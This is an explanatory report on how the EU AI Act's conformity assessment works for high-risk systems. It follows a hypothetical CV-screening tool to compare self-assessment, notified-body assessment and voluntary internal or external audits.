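# What AI audits and external assurance can add to an AI Act conformity assessment

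## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the kinds of outside check

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Its requirements depend on the risk a system poses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, and notes that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. High-risk systems fall between these two groups. Companies may sell them, but the Act places its strictest product requirements on them because they can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

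Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the company responsible for it must carry out a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the company does this assessment itself, and no outsider has to review the result first. Whether a further check is worthwhile depends on what the law already requires and on the kind of check.

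### Providers, deployers and a CV-screening tool

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the rules also cover providers based outside the Union that place systems on the Union market.

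In a hypothetical example, a software company with about forty staff sells an ordinary CV-screening tool to a large private employer that receives tens of thousands of applications a year. The tool scores each application against the job description and ranks the applicants. The employer's recruiters see the applicants in ranked order. They can open any CV and override the ranking, but they rarely have time to reach the end of the list.

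The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider knows how it built and tested the tool, while the employer knows who applies and what its recruiters do with the ranking. The applicants know neither, and they bear most of the harm if the scores are wrong.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route applies to products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets two conditions for this route. The system must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, and the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case.

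*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this route. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, where sector law governs and most of the AI Act does not apply directly.

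The other route depends on use. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", which describes the CV tool. The intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises ranking therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by calling the tool a filing aid in the manual.

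Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk of harm. Article 6 allows this for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work that a person has already finished, for detecting patterns in past decisions, and for preparatory tasks. A provider relying on one of these exceptions must document its reasoning and register the system. The exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects of them.

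The European Commission's *Employment* page gives worked examples, one very close to the CV tool. The Commission treats a ranking tool as high-risk even where recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. It exempts a tool that only organises the information in CVs into a searchable database. These examples belong to guidance put out for comment in May 2026, and *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) carries a disclaimer to that effect, so a provider with a borderline tool should not treat them as settled. The CV tool is not borderline, because scoring someone's fitness for a job looks like profiling on any natural reading, and that alone would rule out the exceptions.

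### What the law requires of a high-risk system

A conformity assessment covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 8 creates a general duty to comply with them, and Articles 9 to 15 set out the specific requirements.

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life and identifies, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
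- Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing, along with measures to detect and correct bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, for which small companies may use a simplified form.
- Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically while it operates.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency, including instructions for use, for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly.
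- Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system effectively.
- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

This involves a good deal of judgement. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, and requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it gives no figure for the thresholds or the acceptable risk. The CV provider might decide that a two-point difference between men's and women's average scores is tolerable, and in a self-assessment nobody else has to agree before the tool goes on sale.

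### When the duties start

The original Act would have applied these duties to Annex III systems, including the CV tool, from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems that are high-risk under Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the two main reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

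Any assessment that the CV provider finishes before 2 December 2027 is therefore preparation. The amendment did not postpone the part of the Act containing Article 43, which sets out the assessment procedures, but it did postpone the classification rules, the requirements and the provider's own duties until that date. An early assessment can still expose gaps, and much of the documentation should carry over. But the provider will have to revisit the assessment once the remaining standards are published and again whenever the tool changes.

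Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are also exempt on the same condition. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software company sold its tool in 2026 and leaves the design unchanged, the employer could still be using it in 2029 without anyone having had to assess its conformity. It is unclear how many vendors can leave a product unchanged for that long.

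### Audit, assurance and the other words for checking

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with reported findings. For the CV tool, an auditor might submit a thousand pairs of CVs, each pair differing only in the applicant's first name, and report how often the two scores differed by more than an agreed limit. Assurance is a stated conclusion, backed by evidence, that lets people who did not do the checking rely on a claim. The auditor provides it by signing a statement that the differences stayed within the limit and setting out the evidence, so the employer can rely on the result without repeating the test.

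An inspection is usually narrower and covers a particular item at a particular time. For example, an inspector could check that the version installed at the employer's offices keeps logs and that its override button works.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets a specified standard. The software company might obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Accreditation is a recognised authority's confirmation that a certifier or testing body is itself competent and impartial, so holding a certificate does not make a software vendor "accredited". In Germany, the national accreditation body, DAkkS, grants accreditation.

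Any of this work except certification and accreditation can be done by a first, second or third party, which differ in their interest in the result. In a first-party check, the provider examines its own system. This includes the self-assessment that the Act allows and a review by the provider's internal audit department, even if that department reports straight to the board. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as the employer trying the tool on last year's applications before it signs the contract. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both the provider and the user, such as an outside audit firm with no stake in the sale or use of the tool.

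Researchers often use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts as third-party any assessment by people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so the provider's own internal auditors could qualify. The stricter sense, which excludes the provider's own staff, is more useful to a buyer. The main reason for wanting a third party is to avoid conflicts of interest, and internal auditors still work for the company selling the system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that outsiders may not get the data and information they need.

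"Audit" and "assurance" are harder to define, because authors draw the line between them in different places. Kim and colleagues take their distinction from business accounting. In their usage, an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and tends to be punitive, whereas assurance also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

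Their distinction mixes up what the checker examines, when the check happens and how constructive it is, though these can vary independently. For example, an internal audit can examine processes before launch and be entirely constructive. From here on, therefore, "audit" means the examination and its findings, and "assurance" means the conclusion on which others can rely. A confidential audit may uncover serious faults without giving anyone outside the company any assurance.

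### Four ways an extra assessment could add value

The most obvious gain is finding faults that the provider missed. Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The CV provider might conclude that its data meet this requirement after checking them against applications from office workers, and then sell the tool to an employer that mostly hires warehouse staff with foreign qualifications and gaps between jobs. An auditor who tests the tool on that employer's applications could find a pattern of low scores that the provider could not have seen in its own data. Rerunning the provider's tests on the provider's data is much less likely to reveal anything new.

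An extra assessment can also let outsiders verify claims. If the provider tells customers that its scores do not disadvantage women, neither the employer nor a rejected applicant has any means of knowing whether that is true. An assessment can be worth its cost even if it finds no faults, provided that the people relying on it can see what the assessor tested and what the results were, not just a statement that the tool "passed".

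The third possible gain is getting faults corrected, which requires someone with the authority to change the tool and a reason to do it. The employer could make renewal of the contract depend on a repair and a retest, which a forty-person company would find hard to ignore. Without such pressure, a report can easily lead to no changes. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits are meant to hold organisations accountable but rarely do. Drawing on earlier research, they suggest that one reason is that auditors concentrate on a model's outputs and learn too little about the organisation around it.

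Finally, an outside assessment can cover matters that a conformity assessment does not. A conformity assessment concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and an override button may well satisfy it. The provider's conformity assessment does not test whether this employer's recruiters ever press the button, or how any particular customer carries out the duties that the Act gives deployers. An auditor could check whether the recruiters override the tool by comparing its rankings with the list of people who got interviews. An auditor could also examine a tool that went on sale before December 2027 and has not changed since, which may have no conformity assessment.

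## What an Article 43 conformity assessment establishes and what it leaves open

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, who assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale depends on why the system is high-risk. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, but systems in the other areas of Annex III, including the CV-screening tool, do not. Products under the laws listed in Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with additions from the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) rewrote the rules for these products in July 2026, so guides based on the original Act, or on the Commission's proposal to amend it, are now wrong about them.

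### Biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. For these systems, the procedure depends on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission cites in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between two procedures. It can assess the system itself under Annex VI (internal control), or it can apply for an Annex VII assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. A provider has the same choice if it has applied common specifications, substitute rules that the Commission may adopt when standards are late or inadequate.

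The provider must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it has not fully applied them. It must also use one for any part of a standard that the Commission has cited with a restriction. Most providers can choose any notified body. However, if police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, acts as the notified body.

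### The other Annex III areas

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which range from critical infrastructure to the administration of justice and include employment. The provider assesses its own system whether or not it has applied standards. If it has applied none, its technical documentation must describe in detail what it did instead.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission change this by extending Annex VII, or parts of it, to points 2 to 8 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents or reduces the risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It had not used this power by July 2026, when the recitals to the amendment still described biometrics as the only Annex III area that involves notified bodies.

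### Products under Annex I

The provider of an AI-based medical device follows the assessment procedure in the medical-device rules, and that assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Since July 2026, Article 43(3) has also required an assessment of the provider's quality management system, meaning its policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the system. Annex VII's rules on access to data and models, testing and periodic audits also apply.

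This closed a gap that Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) had identified, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The four experts work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but wrote in their own names. They mapped the procedures in the Annex I laws and found that many examine the product without auditing the provider's quality management system. The Commission had proposed adding that audit but also deleting the rules on testing and access, so some products could have passed without anyone testing the AI. The enacted text includes both the audit and the tests.

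The amendment still lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if its sector's law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. A system that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the sector's procedure. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where a sector's law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full. Machinery no longer follows this route, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

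Notified bodies already working under the Annex I laws may also assess the AI Act's requirements if their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the duties for these products begin. The recitals describe this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for applying. It is therefore unclear whether a body that applied on time but is still waiting for a decision could assess a device in the summer of 2028.

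### What a notified body may test and see

An Annex VII assessment covers the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system. The provider submits both sets of documents to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. Notified bodies must tell each other about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying until one approves.

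The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for its request.

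If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. If it fails, the notified body must explain why. A system that fails because of its training data needs retraining before the provider can apply again.

The notified body must also carry out periodic audits to check whether the provider still follows the approved quality management system. It can visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems, and run further tests on certified systems. For a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the amended Article 75 makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body.

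### The CV provider goes through Annex VI

The internal control procedure is much shorter. *Annex VI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has four brief points, one of them introductory, so the CV provider has three things to do.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. A forty-person company needs written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and monitoring after sale, and a record of who is responsible for them. It can scale these procedures to its size. The July 2026 amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies meet some elements in a simplified way, unless they have partner or linked enterprises, so a start-up that belongs to a larger group may not qualify.

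Next the provider examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements. Under Annex IV, the documentation must state what the tool is designed to optimise, where the training data came from and how accurate the tool is for particular groups of people, and it must include dated and signed test reports. Suppose it shows that the tool learned from the past shortlisting decisions of three customers, all of which mainly hire office staff, and that women score two points lower than men on average. The provider has to judge whether those data are representative enough and whether the difference is acceptable.

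Under Annex VI, the provider examines information already in the file and does not have to run new tests at this stage. The person who examines the file can be the engineer who wrote it, as may well happen in a company of forty people. If the tool is built on another company's language model, the provider also depends on what that supplier discloses. Article 25 requires a written agreement between them on information and technical access.

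In the last step, the provider checks that its development process and post-market monitoring match the documentation. The documentation might require two people to review every new version before release, while the release records show that one version had only a single review. The monitoring plan might include quarterly checks of scores at customer sites, although no customer has agreed to share the data. A conscientious provider can find serious faults this way, but a perfunctory assessment ends in the same declaration, and an outsider has no way to tell which kind was done.

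### The declaration and the CE marking

After finishing the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration must identify the tool, state that the tool complies with the Act, name the person who signed and say that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with EU data protection law, although no step in Annex VI involves checking this. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

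The provider then adds the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface. When a notified body is responsible for the assessment procedure, its identification number follows the marking. The CV tool's marking has no number, so a buyer can tell that the provider did the assessment itself.

Before selling the tool, the provider also registers it in the EU database with a short description, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration, all of which the employer can read. The provider keeps the technical documentation and must show it to the authorities, but doesn't have to show it to customers. Unless the contract says otherwise, the employer gets the assessment's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

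### Certificates and later changes

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I system. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Internal control produces no certificate, so the CV provider's assessment has no expiry date.

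A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whichever procedure applied to the first. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The CV provider would probably need to assess its tool again if it replaced the language model behind the scores. Offering the tool for deciding promotions would change its intended purpose.

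Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require a new assessment, even for a system that continues to learn in use. This is sensible, since otherwise every routine update would restart the procedure. But a provider that describes future changes broadly enough could alter its system a good deal before the law required another assessment.

### Standards and notified bodies in late 2026

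The only standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 concerns quality management under Article 17 and does not provide a method for meeting Articles 9 to 15. A standard also needs a citation in the Official Journal, not just publication by a standards body, to create a legal presumption of conformity. Even with a citation, the effect of this standard is not entirely clear, because Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The July 2026 amendment nevertheless assumes that standards can cover both.

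Because the standards are missing, a biometrics provider seeking an assessment now would have to use a notified body. A manufacturer of an Annex I product cannot yet use the exemption that depends on standards for all the Act's requirements. The CV provider can use internal control, but it has to work out for itself what counts as sufficient accuracy or representative data. Common specifications could substitute for the standards, but they are late too, according to the recitals to the European Union's amendment.

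Article 42 creates a presumption that does not depend on a standard. If a provider trained and tested a system on data reflecting the setting in which customers will use it, the law presumes that the system meets the relevant requirements of Article 10(4). A provider that sells to warehouse operators could rely on this if it had trained and tested its system on warehouse applications. It would still need separate evidence for the rest of Article 10, including the rules on bias.

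Probably very few notified bodies had been designated under the AI Act by late 2026, though the exact number is uncertain. While the amendment was still a proposal, Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, wrote that designation might not begin until early 2027, after the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary measures. If so, no body had been designated for medical AI by the end of 2026. Team-NB also expected bottlenecks before the August 2028 start date, partly because late standards make each assessment more complex.

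The amendment created a list of codes for the types of system a notified body may assess, and it lets some applicants seek designation under the AI Act and a sector's law in a single application. Germany's upper house cleared the national implementing law in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from the TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies. The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, responsible for most AI market surveillance. A provider that needs a notified body should check the Commission's public list, including the codes, before it promises a customer a launch date.

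### What no one has to examine

A conformity assessment covers one system and how its provider develops and monitors it. It leaves out most of what the deployer does, so the provider of a CV-screening system does not have to find out whether a particular employer has told its recruiters to interview only the top fifty candidates. Post-market monitoring may reveal such instructions later if the employer shares its data.

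A system does not go through a conformity assessment if its provider has judged it not to be high-risk under Article 6(3). The authorities can ask to see the provider's reasoning, but the July 2026 amendment removed a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, among other items, from the system's public registration entry. Outsiders who suspect that the provider is wrong therefore have less information than before.

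The assessment also leaves company-wide governance mostly unexamined. The quality management system required by Article 17 concerns the provider's high-risk systems. It need not cover a chatbot the provider also sells to answer applicants' questions, or show whether the board hears about complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 has a broader organisational scope.

A tool's performance can also change gradually. If the employer starts recruiting in another country, the tool may become less accurate even though its code is unchanged. This is not a substantial modification, so Article 43 does not require a new assessment. Feedback can also change the tool gradually. Recruiters mostly interview applicants whom the tool ranked highly, the provider uses those interviews as examples of good applicants when it retrains the tool, and the tool's original preference becomes stronger. If the provider described the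 retraining in its documentation, the resulting change may not count as a substantial modification either.

### The case against self-assessment

Jacobs and colleagues base their criticism on this problem of change. Some AI systems alter their behaviour as they learn, and others are too opaque for a single inspection to show how they will behave. An assessor therefore has to look at how the organisation deals with unexpected results. Written procedures are not enough, because only repeated visits can show whether staff follow them. Annex VII provides for such visits, but Annex VI requires only one assessment, with no outside assessor and no later surveillance.

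The argument is most convincing for systems that learn while in use. It is weaker for a CV tool that stays fixed between releases. Because the applicants such a tool scores can still change, someone needs to re-examine its results from time to time, but this does not require a full audit of the provider's procedures.

Jacobs and colleagues also object to the rule that AI in an Annex I product is high-risk only if that product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from such an assessment, even some whose failure could be fatal, so the high-risk requirements do not apply to the AI in them. Jacobs and colleagues suspect the legislators did not intend this. The July 2026 amendment kept the third-party assessment condition.

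In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a 2025 position paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt, Danos and colleagues argue that self-assessment conflicts with basic principles of independent oversight, above all in areas such as employment and policing, where systems can violate fundamental rights. They want the Commission to use Article 43(6) to require outside audits of all Annex III systems, both before and after sale. They also call for repeat audits, a central register of results and a role for the people the systems affect.

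The institute also objects to how the standards are written. Large companies have the money and staff to help draft them, while civil society groups often attend only as observers. If these standards decide what counts as acceptable bias, a notified body that applies them faithfully will not correct the imbalance, so outside assessment alone would not meet all of the institute's concerns.

The paper's recommendations go further than its evidence. Berendt and colleagues cite a Rotterdam system for detecting welfare fraud and hiring software from the American company Workday as cases where outsiders exposed harms that internal checks had missed. The Workday ruling they cite allowed a collective age-discrimination claim to proceed but did not find that the software discriminated. Neither the company nor the city had carried out an assessment under Annex VI, so the cases provide little evidence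 of how well that procedure works. Both critiques also come partly from people with a professional stake in outside assessment. Two of the Weizenbaum paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company, and DAkkS accredits organisations that do such work.

### What can be said for internal control

The provider takes legal responsibility for the declaration, and a false one can lead to a fine. For breaches of provider duties, the maximum for a small company is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. A CV provider with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000, which is serious but might not outweigh the loss of a large contract.

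Customers and injured people may also sue. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that the CE marking does not protect them from product liability. Product liability matters much more for a surgical robot than for the CV tool. The EU's product liability directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but according to its recitals, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

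Post-market monitoring is a better answer to the criticism that internal control happens only once. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and reviewing information about the system in use, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by September 2027. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. But someone has to notice a breach before the provider can report it, and the employer sees only its own applicants. Under Annex VI, no notified body checks whether the provider is monitoring the system.

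Market surveillance authorities are independent and can investigate and order corrections. An equality body that suspects the CV tool of discriminating can obtain documentation through them, and applicants can complain to them. But the authorities normally act after a system is on sale, and member states have been slow to set them up. It will be some time before anyone knows how many recruitment tools they inspect in a year.

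Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. It does not apply to a private manufacturer or retailer that buys a CV tool, although data protection law may require the company to carry out a separate impact assessment.

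The practical objection to compulsory outside audits is that too few people can do them. If the Commission extended Annex VII to every recruitment, education and credit-scoring system before enough notified bodies existed, providers would have to wait or assessors would rush. Article 43(6) requires the Commission to take capacity into account for this reason. Neither Jacobs and colleagues nor Berendt and colleagues estimate what their preferred system would cost, so it is hard to say how much delay or expense the extra protection would justify. The shortage is a good reason not to require audits everywhere at once, but a weaker reason not to audit a tool that ranks tens of thousands of applicants.

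### What a voluntary audit can and cannot do

A provider that wants outside confirmation for a system under points 2 to 8 of Annex III cannot opt in to Annex VII to obtain a notified body's certificate. Article 43 offers a choice of procedures only to biometrics providers and states that the others "shall follow" internal control. If the others could volunteer for Annex VII, the Act would presumably say so, as it does for biometrics.

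Notified bodies may assess only the types of system for which a member state has designated them. The new list of designation codes includes Annex I products and biometrics, but not employment or the other Annex III areas. The code for AI systems that process text doesn't by itself cover a CV tool, because it describes a technology and is used with a product or biometrics code. A notified body can be involved when a text system is also part of an Annex I product, but only through the procedure for that product's sector.

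The CV provider can hire the same organisation as a private auditor and ask it to work through Annex VII as a checklist. The audit could be demanding and useful, but the result would be a private report. The provider could not present it as a Union certificate or put the notified body's number next to the CE marking.

A presumption of conformity comes from harmonised standards, common specifications and the special cases in Article 42, so a voluntary audit does not create one, however thorough it is. In one of those special cases, a voluntary certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme cited in the Official Journal creates a presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. Otherwise, an audit helps the provider legally only as evidence. The CV provider can put the auditor's test results in its technical documentation and use them to support its own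 conclusion, for which it remains responsible.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified-body assessment (Annex VII) | Voluntary audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Technical documentation, quality management system and development process | Technical documentation and quality management system, with access to data and, as a last resort, the model | Whatever the parties agree, including how an employer uses the tool |
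| Criteria | Requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 17 | Requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, and Article 17 | The law, a standard or limits chosen by the client |
| Assessor | The provider | A notified body designated for that type of system | Internal auditors, a customer or an outside firm |
| Timing | Before sale and after a substantial modification | Before sale and after a substantial modification, with periodic audits in between | At any time, including years after sale |
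| Output | Declaration of conformity | Certificate, followed by the provider's declaration | A report, which may be confidential |
| Legal effect | Allows the provider to add the CE marking and sell the system | Allows the provider to add the CE marking, with the notified body's number, and sell the system | No CE marking and generally no presumption of conformity, but usable as evidence |

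## How to choose between internal audit, an outside auditor and an accredited body

A company that wants a voluntary audit can use its internal auditors, hire an outside auditor, or look for a body accredited for the kind of check the company needs. An accredited body is an outside auditor that a national accreditation body has checked.

The choice depends largely on who needs convincing. Internal auditors usually know the organisation best, but people outside it have little reason to trust their findings. An outside firm starts out knowing much less and sees only what its contract allows.

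| | Internal audit | Outside auditor | Accredited body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the organisation | Usually good, and grows over the years | Has to learn during the job | Has to learn during the job, though some schemes require return visits |
| Access | Broad, if the board backs it | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the contract and the scheme's rules grant |
| Independence | From the audited team, but not from the company | From the company, which usually still pays | The same, with an outside check on impartiality |
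| Competence | Often strong on procedures, weaker on AI | Varies widely | Checked, but only for the accredited activity |
| Confidentiality | Sensitive data stay inside | Some data may have to leave | Some data may have to leave |
| Credibility to outsiders | Low without other support | Depends on the firm and on what it publishes | Highest, for claims within the accreditation |

### Who can see what

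The forty-person company that makes the CV-screening tool almost certainly has no internal audit department. The large employer that uses the tool probably does, and its auditors are well placed to examine what the provider's conformity assessment leaves out. They can get the interview lists, talk to recruiters without first negotiating a contract, and return six months later to check for changes. But they cannot see the provider's training data unless the purchase contract allows it. An outside firm working for the provider can examine the model but has no right to question the employer's recruiters. Any audit that covers both the tool and its use therefore needs the agreement of both companies.

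Internal auditors do not have to be employees. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare an in-house team, an outsourced team and "co-sourcing", in which a company keeps its own head of audit and brings in specialists for particular jobs. They favour co-sourcing. An in-house team can examine sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may think the team is not independent. An outsourced team brings audit experience and looks more independent, but the company has to share more data with it, and it knows less about how staff work. Co-sourcing avoids the worst of these drawbacks, but it requires deciding who is responsible for each finding and who follows it up.

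These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and they concern developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which could be seriously dangerous if stolen. The CV provider's sensitive material is mostly applicants' personal data, and a contract and a secure workspace can deal with much of the risk of sharing it. The provider's main difficulty is cost, because one full-time auditor would be a fortieth of its staff. Outsourcing is more realistic for a company of this size. Gomez and colleagues recount that Monzo, a British online bank, started by outsourcing in 2018 and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

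Keeping evidence confidential can also weaken an external review. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's analysis of sabotage risk. Gomez and colleagues report that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions, without directly inspecting most of the sensitive evidence. A reviewer in that position can judge whether the reasoning is coherent but must take many of the facts on trust.

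### The three-lines model

Many large companies organise this kind of checking using the three-lines model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line is the operating teams, who provide the product or service and manage the risks of their own work. The second line is risk, compliance and similar functions, which advise and challenge the operating teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines the first two lines and reports to the board, while the first two are part of management.

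The employer's recruiters and their managers form the first line. Compliance staff in the second line might require recruiters to read a random sample of low-ranked CVs every month and report how many of those applicants deserved an interview. Internal audit would check whether the recruiters had read the CVs, and whether the compliance staff would have noticed if they had not. The software company is too small for three separate lines, but it can still make sure that the engineer who builds the scoring model is not the only person who approves its tests.

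The three lines of defense model is popular but has little evidence behind it. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Internal audit itself has somewhat better support. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Perceived risk is a weak measure, though, because an audit can reassure a manager without making anything safer.

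Critics whom Schuett discusses point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to share, and may lack the skill to challenge it. Several lines can also create a false sense of security, because everyone assumes that someone else has checked. In the CV example, compliance staff might rely on the provider's fairness report while the internal auditors rely on compliance, so three groups approve the tool but only the provider has tested it.

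The boundaries between the lines are also disputed. The IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model with a revised version on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) writes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision keeps the core structure and expands the discussion of accountability, independence and coordination. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* is more critical, because the revision removes clear examples of second-line functions and leaves unclear where departments such as information security belong. An employer can avoid most of this argument by writing down who tests the CV tool, who questions the results and who tells the board.

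### Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers

According to Schuett (2023), *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the strongest reason for having internal auditors is that boards depend on executives for information. Most board members work part-time and learn about risks from the managers they are supposed to oversee, and those managers may tell the board what it wants to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's report on how large the risks are.

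Schuett applies this to the tests that developers run on their models. A developer may fail to test for an important capability, or its laboratory results may not reflect how the model performs in real use. The people who run the tests often built the model too, so they have a motive to play down bad results. Internal auditors can examine how the company decided what to test and challenge its reading of the results. At the CV provider, they might ask why the engineers compared men's and women's scores but never looked at age or disability. Schuett adds that auditors could give whistleblowers a trusted contact inside the company, although this is not usually part of their job.

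Schuett acknowledges that internal audits annoy people and can delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers may find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. He adds that much depends on the individual auditors. Few people know both AI and internal audit, so he suggests recruiting from both fields and training each group in the other's subject. He also wants outside auditors to complement the internal ones, and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary because developers should not "grade their own homework". The AI Act has no rules on internal audit.

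The case for internal audit rests largely on experience in other industries. When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have an internal audit function, so he could not show what one had achieved there. In the CV example, his argument about the board applies more to the employer than to the forty-person company, where the directors may well work beside the engineers and hear about problems informally. The employer's board is much less likely to know how its recruiters use a ranking, so it could learn something new from internal audit.

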